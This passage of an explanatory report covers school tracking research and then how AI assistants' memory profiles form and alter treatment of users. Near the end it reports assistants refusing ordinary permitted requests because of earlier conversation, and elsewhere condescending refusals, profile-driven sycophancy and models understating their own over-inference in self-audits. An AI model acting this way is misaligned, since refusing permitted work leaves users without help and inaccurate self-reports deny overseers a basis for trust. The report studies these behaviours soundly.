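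The benefit also depended on the teacher. Each section was randomly assigned either a permanent civil-service teacher or a new teacher on a short contract, who had more to gain from good results. Low-scoring pupils gained from tracking only if they had a contract teacher. Civil-service teachers seem to have made more effort than usual only when they were given the upper section.

The trial's closest test of misplacement compares pupils near the middle of the class. Two children with almost the same score could be placed in different sections, where their classmates' average earlier scores differed by 1.6 SD. Eighteen months later, Duflo and colleagues detected no difference between children just above and just below the cutoff, though a loss of about 0.16 SD from being placed in the lower section is within their margin of error. The trial therefore rules out a large loss from placement in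 the lower section, but not one the size of a typical expectancy effect.

### Tracking into separate schools

Governments do not assign whole school systems at random, so research on separate schools relies on comparisons between countries and on reforms. Countries that separate pupils early also differ from other countries in many other ways, so Hanushek and Woessmann (2006), in *Does Educational Tracking Affect Performance and Inequality?*, looked at how each country's results changed between primary and secondary school. Using primary results as a baseline removes national differences that existed before tracking began. Inequality grew most in Germany, Greece, the Czech Republic and Italy, all of which they count as early trackers. Some other feature of secondary schooling in these countries could still be the cause, and with so few countries, one unusual case can change the result.

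Later research mostly agrees that tracking increases inequality. *The Effect of School Tracking on Student Achievement and Inequality* (Terrin and Triventi, 2023) combined results from 53 publications on secondary school tracking. The estimated effect on average achievement was −0.063 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Inequality, measured as either the spread of scores or the strength of the link between scores and family background, rose by 0.117 SD. Terrin and Triventi compare this increase to between a third and almost half of a year's progress at school. The true increase may be larger, because many of the studies tested pupils at 15, when tracking had only just started in some countries. It may also be smaller, because the pattern of results suggests that some studies with weak findings were never published.

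An average effect near zero can hide gains for some pupils and losses for others. The meta-analysis *Four decades of research on the effects of detracking reform* found that when schools stopped tracking, low achievers gained 0.11 or 0.28 SD, depending on the statistical model, while average and high achievers were unaffected. This suggests that tracking had lowered low achievers' performance. But the estimate for low achievers comes from only six studies, and the gap between the two models' estimates shows how much the studies' results vary.

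The evidence that early tracking into separate schools widens inequality is fairly good, but the evidence that every kind of tracking harms low achievers is weak. A review by Julian Betts and Jamie Shkolnik, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that the apparent consensus that tracking harms low achievers rested largely on invalid comparisons. When Betts and Shkolnik compared similar pupils in tracked and untracked American high schools, low achievers were neither better nor worse off with tracking. David Figlio and Marianne Page also found no evidence that tracking harms low achievers in the United States.

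### Why the results differ

The Kenyan trial changed very little except how pupils were grouped. Both sections followed the same national curriculum. Placement depended on exam scores, so parents' wishes and teachers' impressions had little influence, and teachers were assigned to sections at random. The grouping lasted 18 months and did not limit pupils' later options. Pupils could therefore get teaching better suited to their level without most of the usual disadvantages of a low track.

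Permanent tracks often bring those disadvantages. Terrin and Triventi write that in lower tracks, standards and teachers' expectations may be lower and schools may spend less on each pupil, while the best teachers may prefer to teach the academic track. In Germany, until a few years ago, teachers in the academic track also had longer training than the others. Under these conditions, a low-track pupil who only needed slower or clearer teaching of the same material may receive a lesser education.

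Early separation also makes wrong placements more likely, because children develop at different speeds. These errors differ by social class. Terrin and Triventi report that where families choose the track, less advantaged parents may pick a vocational school even for a child with a fairly good record, while better-off parents of similar children tend to pick an academic one. Where teachers decide, their recommendations may favour children from better-off families, partly because those parents press for a higher placement. Tracking can then widen the gap between social classes even if every track teaches its pupils well.

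This explanation fits the evidence, but no study has tested it by varying one feature of tracking at a time. The Kenyan first-grade classes were also unusually mixed. The government had recently abolished school fees, and children who had been to preschool were taught alongside children whose parents had never been to school. Fitting lessons to a pupil's level probably helps more in such a class than in one where most children start at a similar level.

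The two kinds of study also measure different effects. Cross-country research measures whether a whole system does better with tracking, and Terrin and Triventi excluded studies of what happens to an individual who enters one track instead of another. Tracking could have no effect on average achievement and still seriously harm the pupils it misplaces. To measure how a wrong placement affects a pupil, researchers have to compare similar pupils who ended up in different tracks.

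### How many pupils escape a wrong placement

The Netherlands has good records for this kind of comparison. At about age 12, Dutch pupils enter one of five tracks. Three are vocational, one (havo) prepares pupils for college and one (vwo) for university. Pupils often move between tracks. De Ree, Oosterveen and Webbink (2023), in *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers*, report that about 20 percent of pupils whose teachers recommend havo are in vwo four years later, and that another 20 percent have dropped to the track below.

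De Ree and colleagues cite research on Dutch pupils near the boundary between tracks, which found that the youngest in a school year were more likely to move up to a higher track later. Older pupils more often start in a higher track, but studies in Germany and the Netherlands found that this advantage disappears with time. Perhaps teachers mistook some children's immaturity for a lack of ability, and later moves between tracks corrected this.

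Figures on movement between tracks can't show whether the system corrects most of its errors. School records look the same for a pupil who stays in a low track for four years because she belongs there and for one who would have managed the higher track but never got the chance.

De Ree and colleagues used a national test to separate the two cases. Primary teachers recommend a track in March, and pupils take the test a month or two later. If a pupil scores above a fixed cut-off, her teacher must consider a higher recommendation. Pupils who score just above the cut-off are almost identical to those just below it, but slightly more of them start in the higher track. The extra share was about 4 to 10 percent of pupils, depending on the group. The researchers then estimated where these extra pupils were four years later and where they would have been if they had started in a lower track.

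| Teacher's first recommendation | Higher track at stake | In the higher track after four years only if they started there | In the lower track after four years wherever they started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle vocational track | Top vocational track | 92% | 8% |
| Top vocational track | Havo | 51% | 49% |
| Top vocational track or havo | Havo | 98% | 2% |
| Havo | Vwo | 67% | 33% |

De Ree and colleagues call the pupils in the third column "trapped in track". They conclude that the first recommendation was too low for most of the pupils who moved up because of the test. They also looked for "slow starters", who reach the higher track only if they begin in the lower one, but found no strong evidence of them. Starting in the lower track to build confidence or basic skills does not seem to have worked better for these pupils.

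The result was weaker in a fifth group, whose teachers had recommended either havo or vwo. About 52 percent of those who started in vwo because of the test were in vwo four years later, compared with about 36 percent of similar pupils who had started at a lower level.

The percentages in the table are also imprecise. For pupils with a havo recommendation, the best estimate is that none of those who started lower would have moved up, but the margin of error allows for as many as 30 percent, and for nearly half in the third row. Some pupils in that row may also have kept their place by repeating a year, because the share of pupils progressing normally through school fell by 3 percentage points at the cut-off.

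The comparison included only pupils whose test scores were high for the recommendation they received. Teachers were most likely to have underrated these pupils, so the percentages do not show that teachers misplace most Dutch pupils. The outcome is also the track a pupil attends, not how much she has learned. If schools rarely move pupils up, those who start in a low track will stay there regardless of what they know.

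A higher track may not be better for a pupil in the long run. Borghans, Diris and colleagues (2019), in *The long-run effects of secondary school track assignment*, studied pupils whose achievement put them on the boundary between two tracks. Higher placement had negative long-run returns at the middle boundary, and at the upper boundary its returns were low compared with the extra education it required. They attribute part of this to motivation and to what the pupils went on to study. A pupil can therefore be placed below the level she could have reached at school without being harmed later in life.

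Despite these limits, the Dutch study is strong evidence that early placement can be self-fulfilling. Among similar pupils, the starting track often determined the later one, as Biggs's counterfactual test requires. The result doesn't depend on anyone continuing to believe that the pupil is weak, because a rule about who may enter which track is enough to produce it.

### Reversible and foreclosing adaptation

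In Kenya and the Netherlands, researchers compared nearly identical children just above and below a placement cutoff. In Kenya, the side a child fell on made no detectable difference to test scores, while in the Netherlands it often decided which track a pupil attended four years later. These are different outcomes, but the placements also worked differently. The Kenyan sections taught the same curriculum and the children came back together afterwards, whereas the Dutch tracks teach different material and lead to different qualifications.

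Adaptation is reversible if a misjudged person can still reach everything she would otherwise have reached, with little extra effort. A slower pace, an extra example or an easier first exercise is usually reversible. Adaptation is foreclosing if it withholds material or options that later steps depend on. A course that leaves out algebra also forecloses physics, even if no rule bars the pupil from taking it.

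Many real placements fall between the two. A Dutch pupil can finish one track and then enter the next one up, which is called "stacking" diplomas. This usually takes an extra year, which de Ree and colleagues estimate costs about €10,000 in schooling, not counting the delay in starting work. Some Dutch schools reduce the problem with "bridge" classes, which combine two tracks and delay the choice by a year or two.

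Reversible adaptation can also close off options if it lasts long enough. A pupil who spends two weeks on easier work can rejoin her class easily. After two years, she may be free to move up but unable to follow the lessons, because her classmates have learned things that nobody taught her. The label on a placement is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do. Better guides are how much material the person is missing, how quickly that amount is growing, and whether anyone will test her on work above her current level.

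If the AI tutor wrongly marks a learner as weak and explains fractions more slowly, but still takes her on to algebra, she will probably lose some time. If it drops algebra from her lessons, she falls further behind each month and has no chance to show that the entry in its user model was wrong. Because she has no classmates, only the tracking evidence on the level of the material and access to later work applies to her.

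## How an assistant forms its profile of a user

An AI assistant's software selects what to record about a user from what she types, often without telling her. Its judgement of her has no built-in check like the national test that gives some Dutch pupils a second chance at a higher track. The risk of a false entry such as "weak at mathematics" depends on how the software turns conversations into a profile.

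### From conversation to profile and back

Most assistants with persistent memory build a profile of a user from her conversations. The software picks out what seems worth keeping, either during a conversation (extraction) or later, by going through many conversations in the background (synthesis), and stores it as short notes or a prose summary. When the user returns, the software retrieves whatever seems relevant to her new request and inserts that text into the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The language model itself is the same for every user, so the inserted text is its only information about her past.

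Extraction and synthesis can go wrong in different ways. A tutor that writes a note during the learner's first bad session has only that session as evidence. A background process that runs a month later could also use the better sessions that followed, but it could just as well combine unrelated remarks, such as a complaint about homework and a joke about being bad with numbers, into a trait the learner never described.

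*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system may never retrieve a preference it has stored.

### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do it

OpenAI launched "saved memories" for ChatGPT in April 2024. These were notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, which OpenAI says it did only when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip. The notes went out of date and could contradict each other. The technology site Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose notes included both training for a marathon and a sprained ankle.

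In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming" to ChatGPT, a background process that goes through past chats and writes memories from them. At first it only supplemented the saved notes. Since a redesign in June 2026 the whole memory system has been based on it, and it continually updates a broad summary of the user. Some users can still choose the old list of notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches a user's history only when past context is likely to improve the answer. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, but it may leave out details that ChatGPT uses.

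Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with its assistant, Claude. In the older design, which some business customers still have, Claude summarises a user's conversations, combines the summaries into a single synthesis every 24 hours, and reads that synthesis at the start of each new conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that in the new design, Claude writes short files on separate topics while the user is still chatting. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take account of it in the next conversation. But this speed may mean that a remark enters the profile before Claude has anything to weigh it against. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives health, religion and politics as examples, but not school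 performance. Customers on paid plans can also have Claude search their old chats directly, which bypasses the topic files.

Google's assistant, Gemini, uses past chats to generate "personalised insights", according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). These may draw on sensitive information the user has typed. Google's *Make the switch* describes how users can also import a summary that a different assistant has written about them, so a false trait could carry over from one company's product to another's.

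With a user's permission, Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature looks beyond conversations to her email, photos, web searches and YouTube history. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that this material often far exceeds the limit of about a million tokens (words or parts of words) that the model can read at once. The system therefore searches for the pieces relevant to each request and adds them to the model's context. If a user asks for restaurants near her hotel, Gemini looks in her email for the hotel booking and for earlier restaurant reservations that suggest what she likes. Gemini therefore forms part of its profile of her only when she asks a question. A wrong conclusion formed this way may not be stored anywhere, but Gemini can reach it again whenever it finds the same evidence.

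### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a real product. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data under the EU's privacy law and donated it. The data from 65 of these users contained 2,050 saved memories, or about 32 each.

Only 84 of the entries (4 percent) followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the rest without a request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words like "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that saved memories relied on strong cues. Most of the information in the profiles came from things users said while doing other tasks.

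Fifty-two percent of the entries contained psychological information, and nearly three-quarters of those recorded something the user wanted. Emotions were much rarer. This fits OpenAI's stated preference for lasting information over passing details. About 28 percent of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7 percent contained a specially protected kind, most often about health. These two figures are rough, because a language model sorted the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time.

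A small number of entries recorded what a user knew, though about half of the users with memories had at least one. One entry noted that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was and had since learned that it is a project management tool. An entry like this is harmless if it includes what the user learned. If it recorded only that the user didn't know, it would be out of date by the end of the conversation in which ChatGPT wrote it.

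Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories are mostly faithful to what users said. Their headline figure is that, on average, 84 percent of the words in an entry also appeared somewhere in the user's messages or earlier memories. But an entry can share most of its words with a user's message and still be wrong, as when "my brother finds algebra hard" becomes "the user finds algebra hard". The average was only 47 percent when the researchers compared entries with just the message that had triggered them. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because a longer text will contain more of any entry's words.

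In a second, more informative test, the researchers had a language model judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. The last two groups amount to about three doubtful entries per user. One recorded a request for bands like Nirvana as "User likes Nirvana", which is reasonable, without marking it as a guess. The true share of doubtful entries may be lower, because some of those rated unsupported came from uploaded files the judge had not seen. It may also be higher, because the history included earlier memories, so an entry that repeated an old mistake could count as supported.

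### What models add when they know three facts

ChatGPT's saved memories usually stayed close to what the user had said. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested what happens when a model has to produce something personal but knows almost nothing about the person. Its benchmark, MirageBench, uses 150 invented users with 15 attributes each, but the model sees only three facts about each user. For example, it sees that one user works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, enjoyed going rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over his coffee.

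Twelve models each carried out six tasks for every user, such as suggesting a birthday present or describing the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then picked out all 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four categories. A grounded claim restates one of the facts. A reasonable claim goes one common-sense step further, as when a user who has been watching anime until 4 a.m. "might be a night owl". A stereotype claim relies on the user's job or group, as when a software engineer's flat is said to have a modern, functional design. A fabricated claim has no basis in the facts. The over-inference rate is the share of claims that are stereotype or fabricated claims.

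The models' over-inference rates ranged from 35 to 49 percent and averaged 41.6 percent. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rates, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest. More capable models don't always do better, though, as DeepSeek's larger model had a slightly higher rate than its smaller one. To check the judge, a person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing its answers and agreed with it 95 percent of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

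The task made more difference than the model.

| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
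| Choose a $100 birthday present | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

These rates are too high to use as estimates of how many errors a stored profile contains. Three facts aren't enough to work out what someone's flat looks like, but the instructions told the models to be specific and personal. Similarly, a letter of recommendation has to include praise. Sun and colleagues count such claims as over-inference even when the task calls for them, and they accept that some of the rates are therefore upper bounds. Someone who asks a chatbot to describe her home also knows that it is guessing. Finally, the rates count all unsupported claims, some of which will happen to be true.

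When Sun and colleagues simply asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts and give their reasons, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the claims incorrect. This is far below the over-inference rate, and although the two measures differ slightly, the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. The difference between the tasks also helps explain why the ChatGPT audit found relatively few doubtful entries, since writing a memory note is closer to listing facts than to composing a letter. The greater danger is that a model invents something while doing a task and the memory system later treats the finished text as evidence. For example, an AI tutor writing an encouraging end-of-term report is likely to include details that nobody has checked.

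### Why a model's own audit misleads

Having a model check its own claims before saving them may not be a reliable safeguard. After each task, Sun and colleagues asked the model to sort its claims into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B classed only 13 percent of its claims as over-inferences, the lowest figure of any model, but the judge put its rate at 48.7 percent, the highest. A company choosing a model by these self-assessments would therefore have picked the one the judge rated worst. Kimi-K2.5 classed 58 percent of its own claims as over-inferences, the highest self-assessed rate, while the judge put its rate at 43 percent, close to the average.

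Across the twelve models, lower self-reported rates of over-inference tended to go with higher rates from the judge (a rank correlation of −0.60, with a margin of error from −0.90 to +0.06). This pattern could be chance, because there are so few models and several come from the same companies. The results still make it unlikely that self-reports are a good guide to which model over-infers least.

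Sun and colleagues suggest that some models are stricter than others about what counts as a reasonable inference. A model's self-audit could still often distinguish better from worse responses by that same model. The researchers compared responses from the same model that had more over-inference than usual with responses that had less. Given one of each, the self-audit identified the worse response 58 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 74 percent of the time for nine of the twelve models. Guessing would be right half the time. A developer can therefore use self-audits to find a particular model's more doubtful claims, but needs an outside judge to compare models, because each model may apply a different standard.

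### How guesses pile up

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot on memory. Each model started with three facts about a user and then received eight messages from that user, one at a time. After each message it updated a structured profile with sections for observed facts, preferences, personality, demographics and predictions.

GPT-5.5's profile of the user grew from about 18 inferred attributes after the first message to 125 after the eighth. For nine of the twelve models, the number of attributes rose at a nearly constant rate. The five fastest-growing profiles lost at most 5 percent of their attributes from one message to the next. GPT-5.4-nano replaced about 80 percent of the attributes in its profile each time and ended with roughly as many as it started with.

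The models in the pilot were instructed to add entries and to remove one only if the new message directly contradicted it, so the growth is partly a result of the instructions. The differences between models are more telling, since all of them had the same instructions. It is also telling that the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it, although the instructions allowed this. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" after the second message and kept it after the seventh, in which the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The pilot covered only two invented users, which is too few to show how often this happens. If it is common, the order in which a tutor sees a learner's good and bad weeks could matter a great deal.

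Sun and colleagues recommend that systems label each profile entry as stated by the user, inferred from specific evidence, or generated without evidence. This idea is similar to Rich's confidence ratings.

### Guesses from stereotypes

Like Rich's program Grundy, current models use assumptions about groups to fill gaps in their information about a user. MirageBench tests this with 150 users, split evenly into three types. Stereotypical users fit common expectations, like a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Counter-stereotypical users go against them, like a male kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. Neutral users neither fit these expectations nor go against them.

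The over-inference rate was 44.8 percent for stereotypical users, 43.9 percent for neutral users and 37.0 percent for counter-stereotypical users. All twelve models had a higher rate for stereotypical users than for counter-stereotypical ones, by 4 to 10.5 percentage points. This is probably because the three known facts sometimes clashed with the stereotype, which gave the model less basis for further guesses. If so, a model is more cautious about an unusual person only when it knows what is unusual about them. An atypical kindergarten teacher who has mentioned only his job gets no such benefit, and guesses based on what kindergarten teachers are usually like will be wrong about him more often than about most of his colleagues.

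Sun and colleagues cite Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández's *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), along with two other studies, for the finding that models' stereotype-based inferences about users can persist even when users explicitly disclose their identity. These inferences can come from patterns learned in training, without any memory entry. Persistent memory makes the problem worse if the system saves the inference, because the assistant will treat it in later conversations as something already known about the user. For example, a model that associates a learner's name or writing style with weak mathematics could record her ability as low before she has answered any questions.

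### Errors in the products people use

The companies acknowledge that their systems make false inferences. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might infer that the parent loves golf, when the parent goes there because of a son. Venkatachary adds that Gemini may suggest heavy metal concerts to someone who once bought tickets for a brother, or recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. Each inference is plausible and based on real evidence, which would make the error hard for another model to detect.

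In describing their memory systems, none of the three companies reports how often the systems store false traits. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. None of these criteria measures whether an inferred trait is true, so a system could do well on all three while storing false traits. The ChatGPT audit comes closest to measuring an error rate, but it covered only saved notes, and background synthesis has since taken over much of their role. It also checked whether the notes matched what users had typed, not whether they were true.

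The error rate of inferred traits in deployed products is therefore unknown. Researchers could estimate part of it by asking users to mark each trait in their own profiles as true or false. This would work for interests such as golf and heavy metal, but less well for "weak at mathematics", because a learner may well agree with that entry after a bad week even if it is wrong.

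## How a stored profile changes what the user receives

A false entry in a user's profile can hold her back only if it changes what the system gives her. Researchers test for this by sending a language model the same request with different information about the user and comparing the answers. Any consistent difference comes from that information.

For a profile entry to make itself come true, its content has to affect how the assistant treats the user. A learner recorded as "weak at mathematics", for example, would have to receive worse teaching than if the entry were "average at mathematics". A difference in treatment between users with and without profiles is not enough, because an assistant might be warmer to everyone it has a profile of, whatever the profile contains.

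### Profiles and agreement

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the study's chatbot for the things they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" They adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no information about the user, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile that summarised the history.

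| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

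In three of the five models, the profile raised agreement far more than the conversations it summarised. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. Two other results support their suspicion. Agreement rose by 5 to 15 points in three models when the context was unrelated conversations with no details about the user. And in the two models where the researchers checked, how well the model had understood the student's personality made no significant difference to agreement.

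The extra agreement therefore seems to come from having a profile, more than from its contents. That could leave any learner with less criticism than she needs, but it wouldn't hold back learners marked as weak more than others. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

What the model had inferred about the user did matter in a second test, on politics. Students rated how closely two models' explanations of American policy issues matched their own views. Adding the conversation history made no difference on average. But students rated the match a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when a model had inferred their politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing. So models can act on an inferred trait that the current question doesn't mention.

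### Questions with the same answer for everyone

Political explanations can reasonably differ between readers, but when a question has one right answer, changing that answer because of the profile is an error.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model must choose the emotion he is most likely to feel (joy). Kevin is not the user, so the user's life should not affect the answer. The researchers gave the models profiles of 30 users, each in an advantaged version, with money and useful connections, and a disadvantaged one. They removed questions whose answers might reasonably vary between social groups.

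Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 percent without a profile, 80 percent with an advantaged user's profile and 77 percent with a disadvantaged user's. Seven models scored significantly higher with one version of the profiles than the other. Six of these did better with the advantaged version, but only by 1 to 5 points. For Claude, as in the sycophancy study, having any profile affected the results more than what the profile said.

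Fang and colleagues also tested three models on requests for emotional advice, such as what to do about anxiety before a presentation. By an expert ranking of the options, Claude 3.7 gave women and non-binary users worse advice than it gave men, while a small Qwen model did the opposite. Since the direction depends on the model, it is hard to predict which users will get worse advice.

In an earlier study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described a user with little education. On school science questions, GPT-4's drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude refused to answer almost 11 percent of the time for foreign users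 with little education, compared with 3.6 percent with no biography. About 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. The biographies were close to caricature, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept, and these models are now more than two years old.

Recent work on saved memories finds similar problems, and *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) also documents models applying preferences where they are irrelevant. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a case where remembered information about a user sways a model's answer on whether Einstein said a famous line about insanity. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a stored style preference led models to leave safety information out of later answers on unrelated subjects. The user can't tell what a short answer has left out, even though an entry like "prefers short answers" looks harmless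 and she may well have asked for it.

### Teaching that depends on the learner's label

Most experiments on teaching vary the learner's background rather than her ability. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose or write an explanation for a student with a single stated characteristic, such as a low income or a disability. The level of the explanation varied with every kind of characteristic they tried, most of all with income, but the direction of the difference was much less consistent. GPT-4o gave disabled students harder texts than it gave other students when it chose between existing news articles, but easier ones when it wrote its own explanations.

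Gupta, Patil and colleagues (*Compounding Disadvantage*, 2026) tested four models on profiles of Indian and American students, each combining several characteristics. They measured the reading level of the models' explanations in US school grades. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of entrance-exam problems were 0.4 grades simpler for low-income Indian students than for high-income ones, and 0.6 grades simpler for low-income Americans. Disability, a less prestigious college and, in India, schooling in a language other than English also tended to lower the level. Race, caste and gender usually made no significant difference. The gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grades, although the models had no information about how well any of the students did in their subjects.

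Reading level is an imperfect measure of teaching because the formulas count features such as word and sentence length. Gupta and colleagues print two explanations of the same circuit problem whose reading levels are ten grades apart. The simpler one uses so much space on basic definitions that it reaches the length limit before the advanced steps, so the student misses them. But both explanations also subtract voltages in a way that doesn't work for alternating current, and reading-level formulas can't detect that error.

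Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) examined teaching methods more directly in *EduFair-Bench*. Five AI tutors, including GPT-5-mini, taught mathematics, physics and chemistry to a simulated student. The student's behaviour stayed the same while the tutor's information about their gender, family income, first language or immigration background changed. Another model judged whether the tutor recognised mistakes, broke problems into steps, suggested a useful next step, held back the answer and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

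Zhao and colleagues report differences on a scale from 0 (no consistent difference between two groups) to 1 (one group always does better). In mathematics, the largest value was 0.17, for useful next steps. At that value, one group came out ahead in roughly 58 percent of the comparisons that showed a difference, with larger differences weighted more heavily. Values this low should be read cautiously, since chance alone would produce about 0.07 or 0.08 in a comparison over 150 questions. In physics, GPT-5-mini's average of 0.21 for differences by first language is harder to dismiss. These values measure how much the teaching differed, not which group got the better teaching, and because the students were simulated, the results can't show whether anyone learned less.

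In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested the nearest equivalent to the label "weak at mathematics". They had four models, including GPT-4o, comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. Each model commented on the same essay several times, with different instructions. In one version, the researchers added that the student "does not meet academic standards in this class", and in another that the student exceeds them.

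The models gave students labeled as low achievers more feedback on spelling, grammar and unclear sentences, often as short commands. Students labeled as high achievers more often got suggestions for strengthening or extending their argument. The models advised students labeled as having a learning disability to write shorter, simpler sentences. Students labeled as unmotivated got more enthusiasm and less high-level criticism, so a label can make feedback sound kinder but less useful.

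Tan and colleagues also measured how often the feedback used the 20 words most typical of comments to low achievers. With no information about the student, these made up 10.6 percent of the words, excluding very common words and words about the essay topic. Labelling the student a low achiever raised this share by 2.4 percentage points, and labelling the student a high achiever lowered it by 4.3. The models' normal feedback was therefore closer to what students labelled as low achievers got, and much of the gap came from better treatment of students labelled as high achievers. The labels often affected the wording about ten times as much as the real characteristics of the student or the essay did.

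The researchers picked these words because they distinguished the two sets of comments, so some gap between low and high achievers was guaranteed, and the kind of difference matters more than its existence. A student who hears mainly about spelling will probably get better at spelling, but she gets less help with argument, which she would need to move up. Feedback like this could make a false label true. The study didn't follow any students to check, and all four models are old.

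Some tutoring programs have rules that adjust difficulty based on the pupil's profile. *ECNUClaw* (Zhou, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes an open-source study companion for schoolchildren that scores each pupil's self-efficacy, her belief that she can succeed, from 0 to 1. The score falls when she types words such as "can't", "wrong" or "stupid". If it drops below 0.3, or the program has counted more than five signs of frustration, the program instructs the language model to encourage her more, lower the difficulty and avoid correcting her errors directly. In one example, when a pupil writes that she keeps getting fractions wrong and doesn't think she will ever get it, the program lowers her score by 0.1 and lists fractions as a weak topic. All subjects share one profile, so frustration in mathematics also changes how the companion talks to her about science.

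This is very close to what happened to the learner with the bad first week. However, Zhou and colleagues report no results from real pupils, and the language model may not follow its instructions closely. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' outputs barely changed when researchers altered the context, which suggests that the models were not very sensitive to the learner's state.

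### When past conversations override a request

A learner with a low rating in her profile might ask for harder problems, but whether she gets them depends on how the assistant handles requests that conflict with the profile. Yang studied such conflicts outside education, first by collecting 118 public reports from users.

In one report, a user asked for one more image prompt and said it would be the last attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day, described the requests as procrastination and refused. Another assistant refused a technical request because the user had earlier mentioned sleeping badly. An engineering student said an assistant refused to help choose electrical components while the student was logged in, but helped in detail with the same request after the student signed out.

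Yang searched for complaints like these, so the reports can't show how common the behaviour is. They are also users' own accounts, and some of the 118 concern other problems. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study, describes a case closer to a tutor's profile. A participant was role-playing with an AI companion, and the participant's character began to get better grades over about two years of story time, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student.

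Yang then set up the conflict in an experiment. Each of six models spent ten rounds discussing a personnel decision with a simulated executive, who had removed a senior employee called Alex four months earlier. Depending on the run, the executive was sure the removal had been right, wavered, or came to regret it. He then asked for a document that went against the conversation. This was an offer to reinstate Alex or, if he had come to regret the removal, an announcement that the company would look for someone else. Each model completed 45 runs, for 270 in total.

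In a second scenario, a founder discussed plans to take a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email informing the board of the decision.

| Model | Documents about Alex delivered (of 45) | Delivered documents with unrequested changes | Emails to the board written as asked (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 |
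| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the emails) | 45 | 9 | 0 |

Yang also sent five of the models the requests about Alex with no earlier conversation, and they wrote all 130 documents. The sixth, Gemini, was no longer available. The refusals therefore came from the earlier conversation, not from a general tendency to refuse such letters.

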